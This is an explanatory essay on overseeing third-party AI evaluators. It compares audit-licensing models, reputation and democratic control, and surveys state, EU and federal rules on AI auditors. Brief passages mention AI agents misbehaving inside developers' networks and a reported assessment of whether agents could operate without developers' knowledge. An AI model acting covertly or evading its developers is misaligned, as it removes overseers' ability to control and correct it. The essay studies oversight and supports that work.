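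ISO and IEC have extended this chain to AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation manages its use or development of AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers the firms that certify these systems. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for certification firms that already contains rules on impartiality. Under ISO/IEC 42006, firms must show that the people who audit an AI management system, and those who decide whether to certify it, understand AI and its particular risks. The standard also covers how much time an audit needs, because firms that compete on price have a reason to cut audits short.

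An ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines how a developer manages AI, without testing its frontier models. Suppose a developer's rules require staff to test every new model for its ability to attack computer networks and a manager to approve the result before release. The auditor can pick a few releases and check that records of the tests and approvals exist. The standard sets no level of hacking ability above which the developer must hold a model back. Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certification firm in January 2025. The certificate is some evidence that the company manages AI in an orderly way, but almost no evidence of what a particular Claude model can do.

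Laboratory accreditation is a closer comparison. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to show that its methods are valid for their purpose and that it knows how uncertain its measurements are. A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water can do this by testing samples whose lead content is already known. Nobody has a reference model whose tendency to deceive its developer is known in advance, so even a good evaluator that tests for deception would struggle to qualify.

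### An auditor of auditors for AI

Proposals for AI audits have borrowed from both systems. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audits in fields such as finance, environmental protection and healthcare and found that they differed greatly in design. They sorted the differences under five headings:

- how someone chooses the target of an audit and sets its scope;
- how independent the auditor is, which depends on who selects and pays it and on whether auditors must rotate;
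- what privileges the auditor has, such as access to records and protection from retaliation;
- what qualifications and rules of conduct apply to auditors;
- what must happen after the audit, such as publication.

An inspectorate for auditors deals mainly with qualifications and conduct. The other headings matter because a competent, honest auditor can still work in a badly designed system. Raji and colleagues mention the consultancy ORCAA's audit of software from HireVue, which sells hiring tools. HireVue controlled the audit's public release, and accounts of the findings conflicted. Licensing ORCAA would not have solved this problem, but a rule requiring the client to publish the whole report might have.

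They also noticed that nearly all the audit systems they surveyed had specific standards that limited what the auditor looked for. An organic farm inspector, for example, works from a federal definition of "organic". A PCAOB for AI would start without such a definition because, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, auditors of frontier AI have no generally accepted criteria detailed enough to use.

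Brundage and colleagues want the new body to write its standards in general terms, so that audit methods can change while the standards stay the same. A standard might require an auditor to test a model's safeguards under serious attack without listing the attacks, since a list would be out of date within months. The body would also need to inspect audits without a detailed rulebook, and one way they suggest is to have a second auditor repeat the audit with the same access as the first. This goes well beyond the peer reviews of inspectors general, in which reviewers read the file but don't repeat any of the work. It would catch errors that don't show in a well-kept file, but it would be expensive and would fail if the developer could refuse the second auditor access.

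Their version of the PCAOB would be a non-profit body with legal authority, and a government would give final approval to its standards. It would accredit auditors, check their work, publish analysis of the market, and fine auditors or refer serious cases to enforcement agencies. They prefer this hybrid to an ordinary agency largely because of pay, since the body has to compete with AI companies for staff. They point to similar bodies in other industries, such as FINRA, which supervises US securities brokers, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American electricity grid.

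There are few frontier developers, so some parts of the PCAOB's design would work differently for AI. An AI inspectorate might be able to examine every major audit each year rather than a sample. But leaving developers' names out of its reports would not protect them. If a report criticised the audit of a developer in San Francisco with a newly released coding model, most readers in the industry would know which developer it was.

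The paper's accreditation plan has tiers. An individual auditor would first qualify in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then add endorsements in specialities such as computer security or biological risk. An organisation would be accredited if it had enough qualified staff and a sound quality system. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit. The plan would also train academics, since graduate students and professors have many of the necessary skills and fewer of them depend on AI companies for income. Requiring everyone on an audit to be accredited would initially exclude most of these academics.

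The same shortage of people makes rules against conflicts of interest hard to apply. Many experts own shares in frontier AI companies, often because they used to work there, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from directly holding shares in the company being audited and make everyone else on the team disclose theirs. They would let someone who had recently left the company work on a narrow technical question but not lead the audit.

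They also want auditors to avoid depending heavily on one client. Other professions often cap one client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator paid equally by five frontier developers would get 20% of its fees from each. It would need seven such clients to fall below 15% and ten to reach 10%, and there may not be ten frontier developers that want an audit. The paper accepts that AI may need a higher limit, or that evaluators may have to take on other kinds of client.

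The new body could be influenced by the people it oversees. Its staff would come from the evaluators and the AI companies, and many would expect to go back. Brundage and colleagues propose giving a significant share of the board's seats to people from outside both industries. They also propose funding the body from several sources and letting several governments appoint and remove board members, so that no single government could control it.

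Inspectors backed by several governments would also find it easier to get access to foreign developers. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities kept the PCAOB from inspecting the Chinese auditors of companies listed in New York. Congress passed a law in 2020 that threatened to end American trading in those companies' shares, and the inspectors got access in 2022. A single country could make a similar threat to an AI developer that wanted customers there, but a threat of exclusion from a dozen countries would put more pressure on the developer.

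Legislation takes time, so the paper recommends that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent studies of audit quality in the meantime. Such a study might give several auditors the same evidence and measure how often they agree. If five competent auditors each reached a different conclusion, it would be too early to license auditors based on their conclusions.

The paper suggests that auditors who submit to this oversight should get legal protection in return, provided they act in good faith and follow established good practice. Without it, a small evaluator that publishes a critical finding could face a lawsuit from a developer with thousands of times its income, and might prefer to turn down the riskiest models. The protection would also give auditors a reason to meet the standards even if they never expected an inspection.

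### What current rules say about the auditor

Several governments have written rules for AI auditors, but none has yet created anything like the PCAOB. The rules differ mainly in whether they require an audit and whether they control who may do one.

| Rule | Who may audit | Who approves the auditor | Conflict rules | Who reviews audit quality | Sanctions on the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
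| California SB 813 (voluntary; criteria due by January 2028) | Auditors with proven expertise in AI risk | The state's Government Operations Agency | No dependence on the auditee's management; no pay that depends on results | The agency and legislature receive a yearly report on methods and funding | Suspension or loss of designation |
| California AB 1405 (from January 2029) | Registered auditors | The same agency registers them, without an examination | No job talks during the audit; no auditing of one's own work; a 12-month gap after a related job with the auditee | The agency, after a complaint; the Board of Accountancy for accountants | Removal from the register; referral to the Attorney General |
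| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2028) | A third party with proven competence and experience of using frontier-safety experts | Nobody; the developer chooses | No financial interest in either direction; no pay that depends on results | No body has this specific task | None in the audit provisions |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No compulsory audit | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
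| EU AI Act, some high-risk systems | "Notified bodies" | A national authority | No part in making or selling the systems; no related consultancy | The national authority; the European Commission can investigate | Restriction, suspension or withdrawal of status |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission's AI Office or experts it appoints | The Commission | Experts must be independent of AI providers | The Commission | Loss of the appointment |
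| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Qualified external evaluators | Nobody; the developer chooses | No financial, operational or managerial dependence on the developer | No body has this specific task | None |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | An "independent external auditor or evaluator", undefined | Nobody; the company chooses | None stated | A committee of the company's board receives the reports | None |

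California's Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. One of them, SB 813, lets auditors apply for recognition as "independent verification organizations". The Government Operations Agency must work out the criteria by January 2028, along with procedures for suspending an organisation or ending its designation (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The grounds it must consider include conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and poor cybersecurity. Poor security may be the most important of these for frontier AI, since an evaluator with deep access to a model would be an attractive target for anyone trying to steal it.

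No developer has to use one of these organisations. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises earlier, much stronger versions, in which the state's Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This would have given developers equally strong reasons to seek certification and to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit but need not treat it as decisive.

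The second law, Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, requires anyone who offers or carries out a "covered" AI audit in California to register first, starting in January 2029. An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), applicants must describe their procedures and the standards they apply, and explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, but they do not have to pass a test. The agency may add professional standards later, which could make registration more like a licence.

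AB 1405 would settle some of the cases that Bak-Coleman raised against the evaluators' own standard. Someone discussing a job with Anthropic could not take part in a covered audit of Anthropic. Someone who had left OpenAI within the past year could not audit work there for which they had been materially responsible. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining an auditee for 12 months after the audit. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so an auditor could still hope for an offer throughout and apply the day after the audit ends.

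California's agency can investigate an auditor after someone reports a violation, but the law does not provide for routine inspections like the PCAOB's. The agency may not even see the audit report, which the auditor has to give only to the auditee. An auditee with a lenient report is unlikely to complain. The best source of complaints is probably the auditor's own staff, and the law forbids auditors to silence or punish employees who report them. Auditors must also keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years, so the evidence should still exist if a complaint comes late.

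The law treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's own standards as meeting its requirements on independence and competence. The California Board of Accountancy, rather than the AI agency, investigates complaints against them. The board knows a great deal about independence, but it has much less reason to know whether an accounting firm's team properly tested a model for dangerous biological knowledge.

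Illinois law, by contrast, requires frontier developers to undergo audits but does little to control the auditors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes SB 315 as the first US law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duty applies from January 2028 to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its published safety framework and met the law's other transparency requirements. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must list the people who worked on it and any conflicts of interest they had.

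The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no official has to approve the choice. The Act requires the auditor to be competent and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no generally accepted standards exist yet for auditing frontier AI. The Act bans financial interests only between a developer and its own auditor. If Anthropic still holds a stake in Goodfire, the Act would stop Anthropic, but not OpenAI, from hiring Goodfire as its auditor. California's test is broader. It covers any interest that could reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's objectivity, which might well include a rival developer's stake in the auditor.

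An inspector checking an audit under the Illinois Act might also have few records to examine. To protect secrets, the developer may make the auditor work on its premises and restrict what the auditor writes down, copies or takes away. The state receives the report with the developer's redactions.

California therefore controls who may carry out frontier audits but does not require any. Illinois requires the audits but has no similar control over who carries them out. If California removed an auditor from its register for dishonesty, nothing in the Illinois audit provisions would prevent a developer from hiring that auditor for its annual audit there.

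New York considered an audit requirement and dropped it. In December 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) described the law as requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor each year and publish a summary with appropriate redactions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that this version leaves out the audit. Developers must still disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Readers will learn that an evaluator was involved but will have to judge the evaluator's quality from other sources. A new office in the state's Department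 of Financial Services can make further rules.

The European Union has a full system for licensing auditors, but it mostly covers AI other than frontier models. Some high-risk systems, such as certain facial recognition tools, need approval from a notified body, a private or public assessor designated by a national authority. The authority can withdraw the designation if the assessor does poor work. For the most capable general-purpose models, the AI Act requires developers to evaluate their own models and lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate them itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

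The EU's code of practice for these models, which developers can sign to show they comply with the Act, goes further and generally calls for outside evaluators. The developer decides whether an evaluator has the right expertise and security. The developer can go without one if the model is similar to another that has proved safe enough, or if a search has found nobody qualified. The code contains no procedure for complaints against an evaluator.

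The US Congress has passed no law on AI auditors, but companies have made promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the National Law Review, the Accord describes four layers of control: each company's safety measures, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports. All four layers are inside the company or chosen by it. The Accord does not specify who counts as independent or whether anyone will publish the results, and it sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. It adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

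The FRONTIER Act would put testing requirements into federal law. It has some support from both parties. The Republican Jay Obernolte backs it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called in September for a committee vote. Jefferson Public Radio reports that a group of experts chosen by Newsom has until November 2026 to recommend whether California should require embedded evaluators at the most advanced AI companies. The group will also advise on whether the state should define an adequate AI audit. Without a definition, California's agency will find it hard to discipline an auditor for poor testing, though it will easily be able to discipline one for hiding a conflict of interest.

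### Where licensing could go wrong

A licensing body has little power over auditors it cannot do without. Andersen's collapse left four large firms to audit most of America's biggest companies, and regulators have since worried about losing another. Frontier AI has fewer specialists. If only three evaluators can test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, and the law requires such a test, banning one could delay every developer's next release, and the evaluators would know this. In the earlier example, an auditor that no longer feared for its licence would risk losing only 1,000, and the chance of detection needed to deter it would rise from 1.7% back to 10%. Smaller penalties help here. The PCAOB can bar one partner and leave the firm in business, and an AI overseer could withdraw an evaluator's endorsement for biological risk but let it keep testing for cyberattacks.

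Small evaluators may also struggle to pay for their own oversight. In 2025, when AB 1405 was still a bill, the Government Operations Agency estimated that the programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the whole cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but it would be a significant expense for a non-profit with a dozen researchers. The fee would be much lower if hundreds of firms that audit ordinary AI products also registered, or if the state paid part of the cost.

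Compulsory audits can encourage everyone to do the minimum. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that this happens when an organisation commissions an assessment only to meet a legal requirement, and that assessors can then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan, by contrast, worries that companies will stage tests to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. They could both be right, since a law that requires only a signed report invites box-ticking, which becomes riskier when inspectors read the audit file. So far, the state laws require a signed report but do not provide for inspectors.

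Official status can also give weak tests more authority than they deserve. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had the expertise and no product to sell. Yet, as Raji and colleagues recount, it tested facial recognition products for years without measuring whether they worked equally well for different groups of people. It started to do so only after outside researchers published the *Gender Shades* audit. The institute then found that some products were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

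*Gender Shades* needed no licence. A licensing law could do real harm if it prevented such research, but AB 1405 mostly avoids this. It defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of someone else, so a professor or journalist who tests a chatbot on their own behalf can publish the results without registering. They would still have only the access that the developer gives the public.

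## The view that reputation and open publication keep auditors honest

IBM and Microsoft improved their facial recognition products after *Gender Shades*, although the researchers had no authority over either company. Some people think such publicity can discipline auditors too. An auditor depends on its credibility because an audit report is useful only if people believe it. If readers catch an auditor hiding one bad finding, they have reason to doubt everything else it has published.

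A damaged reputation can cost an auditor far more than a fine. Suppose an auditor has 60 clients who each pay 100 a year. A fine of 1,000 would take two months' income once, while a scandal that permanently drove away a third of the clients would take 2,000 every year. No court has to order this loss, and clients can leave on suspicion, long before anyone could prove misconduct. Readers in any country can also stop believing an auditor, even if they have no vote on how it is regulated.

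Open publication should make auditors' mistakes more likely to be found, since anyone can check a published report, including specialists whom no official inspector would have thought to hire. It also needs no new public body, whereas a licensing system for AI evaluators could take years to build.

### An auditor's audiences

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter developed much of the theory behind this view by studying the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. He told the Harvard Gazette in 2010 that much of the agency's power came from how different audiences viewed it (*Peering into gearworks of FDA*). *Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2011) defines an organisation's reputation as a set of beliefs about its capacities, intentions, history and mission, held by a network of audiences. An audience can be anyone who watches and judges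 the organisation, with or without formal power over it.

Carpenter distinguished four kinds of reputation. An audit office might have a technical reputation for expertise, a procedural one for following the rules, a performative one for getting results, and a moral one for serving a worthy purpose fairly. Few organisations excel at all four, so an organisation tends to protect the one its most important audience values. A food safety agency, for example, will listen closely to food scientists who have no power over it, because it needs them to vouch for its expertise.

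In *The Reputational Basis of Public Accountability*, Busuioc and Lodge (2016) apply reputation theory to overseers themselves. They expect auditors and ombudsmen to be diligent because holding others to account is the only thing they are known for. Legislators can neglect the same task with little damage to their reputations, since voters mostly judge them on other things. An earlier study by Busuioc fits this prediction. The European Union's Court of Auditors and Ombudsman extended their oversight of EU agencies beyond what the rules required, while agency board members and parliamentary committees often neglected theirs. But staff and budgets could also explain the difference, since a full-time audit office has people to do the work.

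The theory also predicts that an auditor that mainly wants to look diligent will concentrate on problems its audience might notice and neglect the rest. Busuioc and Lodge cite research on inspectors who were supposed to detect incidents at industrial sites but focused on those that outsiders could see. An AI evaluator with the same priorities might spend weeks on offensive chatbot answers, which make headlines, and much less time on whether a developer could stop an agent from misbehaving inside the developer's own network.

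### The public record of inspectors general

Inspectors general have one of the largest public records of any auditors. Their council, CIGIE, has run Oversight.gov since 2017. The site collects their reports and lists many of the recommendations that agencies have not yet carried out. Journalists and congressional staff can see what an office found and whether the agency acted on it.

The figures in this record are hard to interpret. An agency may accept 95% of an inspector general's recommendations because they are excellent, or because it already planned to do what they recommend. Claimed savings are similarly unclear. Suppose an office questions $10 million of payments to a contractor, and the agency agrees that $4 million was improper and eventually recovers $1 million. The office can truthfully report $10 million in "questioned costs", and CIGIE adds such amounts to other potential savings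 to reach an annual total in the tens of billions of dollars. An audit that persuades an agency to design a programme better from the start may add nothing to that total.

Paul Light, a scholar of American government, thought that such incentives had shaped the whole system. In *Monitoring Government* (1993), he argued that inspectors general had concentrated on catching breaches of rules after they happened and had done much less to help agencies work well. Catching breaches gave Congress and presidents quick, visible results they could claim credit for. His evidence covers only the system's first fifteen years, but it is what reputation theory would predict.

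Publication works best when an important audience is already paying attention. In 2007, Glenn Fine, then the Justice Department's inspector general, reported that the FBI had misused national security letters, which allow it to obtain telephone and financial records without a judge's approval. Fine could not order changes at the FBI, but Congress held hearings, the FBI's director accepted responsibility, and the bureau tightened its controls. In his book *Watchdogs* (2024), Fine argues that inspectors general can change agencies through investigation and persuasion.

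The FBI also had good reason to look for errors in Fine's report, and enough expertise to find them. Most auditees will check a critical report for errors. But an agency won't complain that its inspector general was too lenient, and outsiders usually can't see the evidence the auditor left out. Publication therefore protects better against unfair criticism than against leniency.

Many reports attract no attention. *Reputation and Accountability Relationships* (Busuioc and Lodge, 2016) recounts a 1970s study that found members of Congress left most executive branch reports unread. One legislator explained, "we have to keep the wastebaskets full to survive." Publication can also depend on the government being audited. Oversight.gov went offline temporarily in October 2025 after the White House budget office withheld CIGIE's funding.

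Publicity can still bring consequences when official procedures stall, as it did for the National Archives' inspector general.

### Whom AI evaluators need to please

AI evaluators have at least four audiences, which want different things from them.

| Audience | What it wants from an evaluator | How it can penalise an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| The public and the press | Clear warnings about dangerous models | Ignore or attack its reports |
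| Donors | Evidence that their money reduces risk | Stop giving |
| Governments | Findings they can use to make and enforce rules | Consult someone else |
| AI companies | Accurate tests, discretion and no surprises | Refuse access |

The companies' penalty is the hardest to avoid. METR's *Featured Research* page lists 22 risk assessments and model evaluations, and marks 19 as partnerships with companies. The three done without company involvement all concern Chinese models that anyone can download, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. METR can test these models without their developers' cooperation, but it needs OpenAI's cooperation to test an unreleased OpenAI model.

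Suppose an evaluator has an unflattering finding about a developer. If it publishes, there is a 30% chance that the developer will refuse it access next time, a loss of 500, so its expected loss is 150. If it softens the finding, there is a 5% chance that someone will find out and it will lose 2,000 in credibility, so its expected loss is 100. If only concern for its reputation kept the evaluator honest, it would soften the finding, even though exposure would hurt it four times as much as losing access. If the chance of exposure were 10%, it would do better to publish.

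Bauer-Kahan said that evaluators are careful because they want companies to let them back in, which suggests that some of them do make this calculation. Her account is second-hand and does not name the evaluators, but METR has publicly described something similar. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without their developers' knowledge or permission. METR acknowledged that it relied on strong working relationships with companies, and that this had affected the project's design and some judgement calls. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also let any company withdraw silently before that company approved the use of its private information.

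Leaving out a claim that the evidence doesn't support is good practice, but the other two choices weaken the reputational pressure on developers. If readers cannot compare the four companies, the worst one's reputation doesn't suffer for its poor showing, and a company that withdraws without public notice avoids embarrassment. METR conceded that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability", though it stood by its conclusions.

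METR volunteered all of this, and careful readers will probably trust it more as a result. But it emphasized different things to different audiences. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), an update for its supporters, called the project "the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date". The update linked to the full report but did not mention the silent exits or the omitted claims. Carpenter's theory would predict this, since donors want to know what their money achieved. Donors who worry about AI could also encourage an evaluator to exaggerate the risks, although METR did report reassuring findings to them, including that agents could not have hidden a large operation from an active company investigation.

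SecureBio was similarly open about its test of OpenAI's Astra model. According to NPR, it disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to five business days and that it had received four. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit the time it had. The disclosure lets readers discount the result, but it did not give SecureBio more time.

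A developer may also choose an evaluator that has less to lose from doing a bad job. METR and SecureBio are known mainly for their research, so an exposed failure could ruin them. In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture for what NPR described as the field's first embedded evaluation partnership. Accenture earns nearly all its money from other work, so it might easily survive having done a poor AI evaluation. But it can also risk offending a developer more easily than a small non-profit can, if it is willing to lose its other business with that developer.

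### Reputations that an auditor has not earned

The argument from reputation assumes that audiences have roughly accurate beliefs about auditors. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reported that, in 2024, many people concerned with AI safety mistakenly thought METR still had access to models before release. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 early in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals, but seemed to have had no special access since.

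METR itself tried to correct the impression that it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and said it had not meant to claim that it was providing meaningful oversight. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. Confidentiality agreements covered all of it, METR had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

This was honest and also sensible self-protection, because people who think an evaluator is watching a developer will blame the evaluator when something goes wrong. A less scrupulous evaluator could have kept quiet and accepted the credit. METR's access has improved since then.

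Bertelli and Busuioc (2020) argue in *Reputation‐Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power* that a strong reputation can weaken accountability even when it is deserved. Politicians who question a widely admired agency risk angering its supporters, so they question it less. They also find it hard to tell real expertise from a convincing appearance of it. For auditors, this is partly an advantage, since a respected inspector general is harder to bully. But the same respect could protect one who has become careless, and legislators who admire a few AI evaluators may see less need for a law to oversee them.

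Evaluators may also use voluntary rules to choose their own overseers. When the European Central Bank was criticized as unaccountable, it volunteered to have its president appear before a committee of the European Parliament, which may have helped it avoid stricter demands. Busuioc and Lodge cite a study of Dutch agencies in which most voluntary procedures were less stringent than legal ones. AEF-1 may be useful and still fit this pattern, because it lets evaluators demonstrate good conduct under rules they wrote themselves.

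### What drove away Arthur Andersen's clients

Arthur Andersen is the most dramatic case of an auditor losing its reputation. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and in January 2002 Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed Enron documents. By the end of August, the firm had stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned its criminal conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing of the firm remained.

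The timing of clients' departures from Andersen weakens this evidence for reputation. In June 2001, the SEC fined Andersen $7 million over false accounts at the refuse company Waste Management, and no comparable exodus followed. Barton (2005), in *Who Cares About Auditor Reputation?*, found that even after Enron's collapse, the great majority of the Andersen clients he studied did not change auditor until prosecutors indicted the firm in March 2002. A convicted firm would normally lose the right to audit listed companies, so clients had to consider leaving regardless of what they thought of its work. Reputation probably made some difference, since clients that attracted more attention from analysts and the press left sooner.

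The evidence from share prices is also inconclusive. Chaney and Philipich (2002) found that shares in Andersen's other clients fell after Andersen admitted destroying documents, which suggests that investors had begun to doubt those companies' accounts. But Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) attributed much of the fall to other bad news at the time, particularly for energy companies.

Clients and investors have trouble punishing a poor auditor early because they cannot tell a careful audit from a careless one. Both usually end in a short opinion in almost identical words, and the working papers are private. Managers who can tell the difference may prefer the careless auditor. A reputation for leniency would then attract clients, as long as investors did not hear of it.

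When only a few firms can do the work, clients may have to put up with misconduct they know about. In 2005, KPMG, one of the four large firms left after Andersen's collapse, admitted criminal wrongdoing in selling illegal tax shelters and agreed to pay $456 million. Prosecutors agreed not to pursue a conviction if it reformed, partly because of the damage its collapse would do, and the firm survived. A large company that wanted to leave KPMG had only three comparable firms to choose from, and some of those might already be selling it consulting services that would bar them from auditing it. The few evaluators able to test AI models for biological risks might be similarly protected from the consequences of misconduct.

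### Waiting for a disaster

Companies' accounts are found to be wrong fairly often, but the worst outcomes that AI evaluators look for may never have happened, so a lenient evaluator can keep a clean record for a long time. Suppose a careful evaluator approves a model that later causes a disaster once in 500 evaluations, and a lenient one does so once in 100. If each evaluates ten models a year, then after five years the careful evaluator has about a 90% chance of a clean record, and the lenient one about 61%. Someone who initially thought an evaluator was equally likely to be either type should still think, after five clean years, that there is a 40% chance it is lenient.

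Smaller failures can provide earlier evidence. Once a model is public, other researchers can test it and may find a dangerous ability that the evaluator missed. They cannot test a model that the developer uses only internally, or a version without its safeguards.

Supporters of reputation have a good reply, which is to let several evaluators examine the same model. Suppose a careful evaluator misses a serious flaw 10% of the time and a lenient one 40% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If both examine ten models that each have such a flaw, the careful evaluator would find, on average, 3.6 flaws that the lenient one missed, and the lenient evaluator would find 0.6 that the careful one missed. Readers could learn which evaluator is more careful within a year or two, without waiting for a disaster.

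This works only where the evaluators' tests overlap, and the open letter of September 2026 calls for evaluators with different expertise. With so few specialists, duplicating every test would be wasteful, but two evaluators could each repeat a small random share of the other's tests.

The two evaluators would also need to record their conclusions before seeing each other's. Otherwise, an evaluator that feared looking foolish could move its findings towards the other's, and their agreement would be weak evidence that the findings were right. When they disagreed, someone would have to find out why, because the evaluator that reported more problems might have raised more false alarms.

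Developers would read the comparisons too. If they could choose which evaluators to invite back, they could use a public record of strictness to find the most lenient one, much as bond issuers once shopped for favourable credit ratings. Having several evaluators per model would put more pressure on them to be honest if someone other than the developer chose at least one.

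## The view that elected government should hold the power itself

If developers should not choose their own evaluators, someone else has to, and many people want that to be someone voters can remove. An inspector general can subpoena records, question people under oath and end careers. An evaluator whose report delays a model's release affects the company's investors, its customers and anyone the model might harm. People in a democracy accept such power from officials partly because they elect the legislature and president who appoint those officials and can replace them. Voters have no such indirect control over auditors who answer only to other auditors.

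Auditors make some choices that expertise cannot settle. Suppose tests show that a new model raises an amateur's chance of producing a dangerous virus from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, and also speeds up vaccine research. An evaluator might be able to measure both effects, but expertise in virology gives them no better claim than anyone else to decide whether the public should accept the risk in exchange for the benefit. An inspector general at a health department faces a milder version of this problem when choosing whether to audit billing fraud or patient safety.

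Elections are an imprecise way to hold auditors accountable, because people cast one vote on taxes, wars and everything else, and very few think about auditors when they vote. The argument also doesn't specify which elected officials should be in charge. Critics of the inspectors general and critics of private AI auditing both use it to support quite different goals.

### The closed circle of inspectors general

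The historian Mark Moyar argued against the inspectors general in an early 2025 Washington Examiner article, *The inspectors general have a circle of unaccountability*. Inspectors general elect CIGIE's leaders, and its chair appoints members of the Integrity Committee, which judges inspectors general. Moyar compared them to members of a country club who would rather keep the peace than report a friend's corrupt contract. In the Wertheimer case, senators forwarded complaints to the committee in April 2017. The committee took almost a year to open an investigation and three more years to finish it. Meanwhile, Moyar wrote, Wertheimer allegedly nicknamed an employee who had met congressional staff "weasel" and handed out copies of a children's book called *Weasels*.

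Moyar does not mention the committee's members from outside the profession. The auditors were slow, but President Biden did not act on their eventual advice to consider removing Wertheimer.

Moyar supported President Trump's dismissal of 17 inspectors general, but his long-term remedy was a new agency, independent of the inspectors general, to police them. House Republicans have instead backed a bill, H.R. 9725, that would abolish CIGIE one year after becoming law. The House Oversight Committee approved it on 22 July 2026, according to the committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Clay Higgins, accused CIGIE's Integrity Committee of partisan bias and of unlawfully expanding its own jurisdiction.

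*Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9725*, proposed by the committee's chairman (Comer, 2026), would give many of CIGIE's tasks to the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The director would write the standards for inspections, mediate when two inspectors general claim the same case, and run the website that publishes their reports. The bill would also end the Integrity Committee.

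The *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026), signed by Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) and other organisations, objects that OMB works under the President's direction and has little expertise in auditing standards. Fifteen former inspectors general and acting inspectors general, who had served under both parties, also opposed the bill in a letter published by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026). Several had run CIGIE, so they were partly defending their own work.

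Their objection is still serious on democratic grounds. The bill would move control of the standards from a closed group of auditors to the President, who is elected but also runs the agencies that inspectors general audit. Supporters of presidential control can reply that the Constitution gives executive power to one elected person, and that an official who issues subpoenas is using that power. Voters could remove a President who shielded corrupt agencies, but only if they found out about the corruption, and reports by inspectors general are one of the main ways they do. Congress has the better claim, since voters elect it too and it does not run the agencies.

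### What Congress can do to an auditor

Congress used several of its tools on CIGIE within two years. In July 2024, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a hearing, *Oversight of the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency* (2024), at which CIGIE's then chair, Mark Lee Greenblatt, had to defend the Integrity Committee in public. That September, the full committee asked GAO to examine how the Integrity Committee worked. GAO's report, published in June 2026, criticized missed deadlines, among other problems.

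The next step was a document request. On 1 July 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to CIGIE's current chair, Cheryl Mason, and gave her two weeks to provide:

- a list of everything CIGIE had done in response to GAO's findings;
- all communications between her office and the Integrity Committee about requests for information from Congress;
- a detailed plan for fixing the remaining problems;
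- ideas for changes that Congress could make.

The four Republicans who signed the letter also said they might take the duty to investigate misconduct away from CIGIE altogether. *Who's Watching the Watchdogs?* (Lucas, 2026) reported on 7 July that CIGIE had acknowledged the letter but not yet answered it. Mason had already told GAO that she accepted all eight of its recommendations "in principle". She pointed out that the Integrity Committee has to borrow investigators from offices with their own priorities. The House committee approved the bill to abolish CIGIE a week after its own deadline. That was too soon to know whether any plan would work, which suggests that the committee's Republican majority had already made up its mind.

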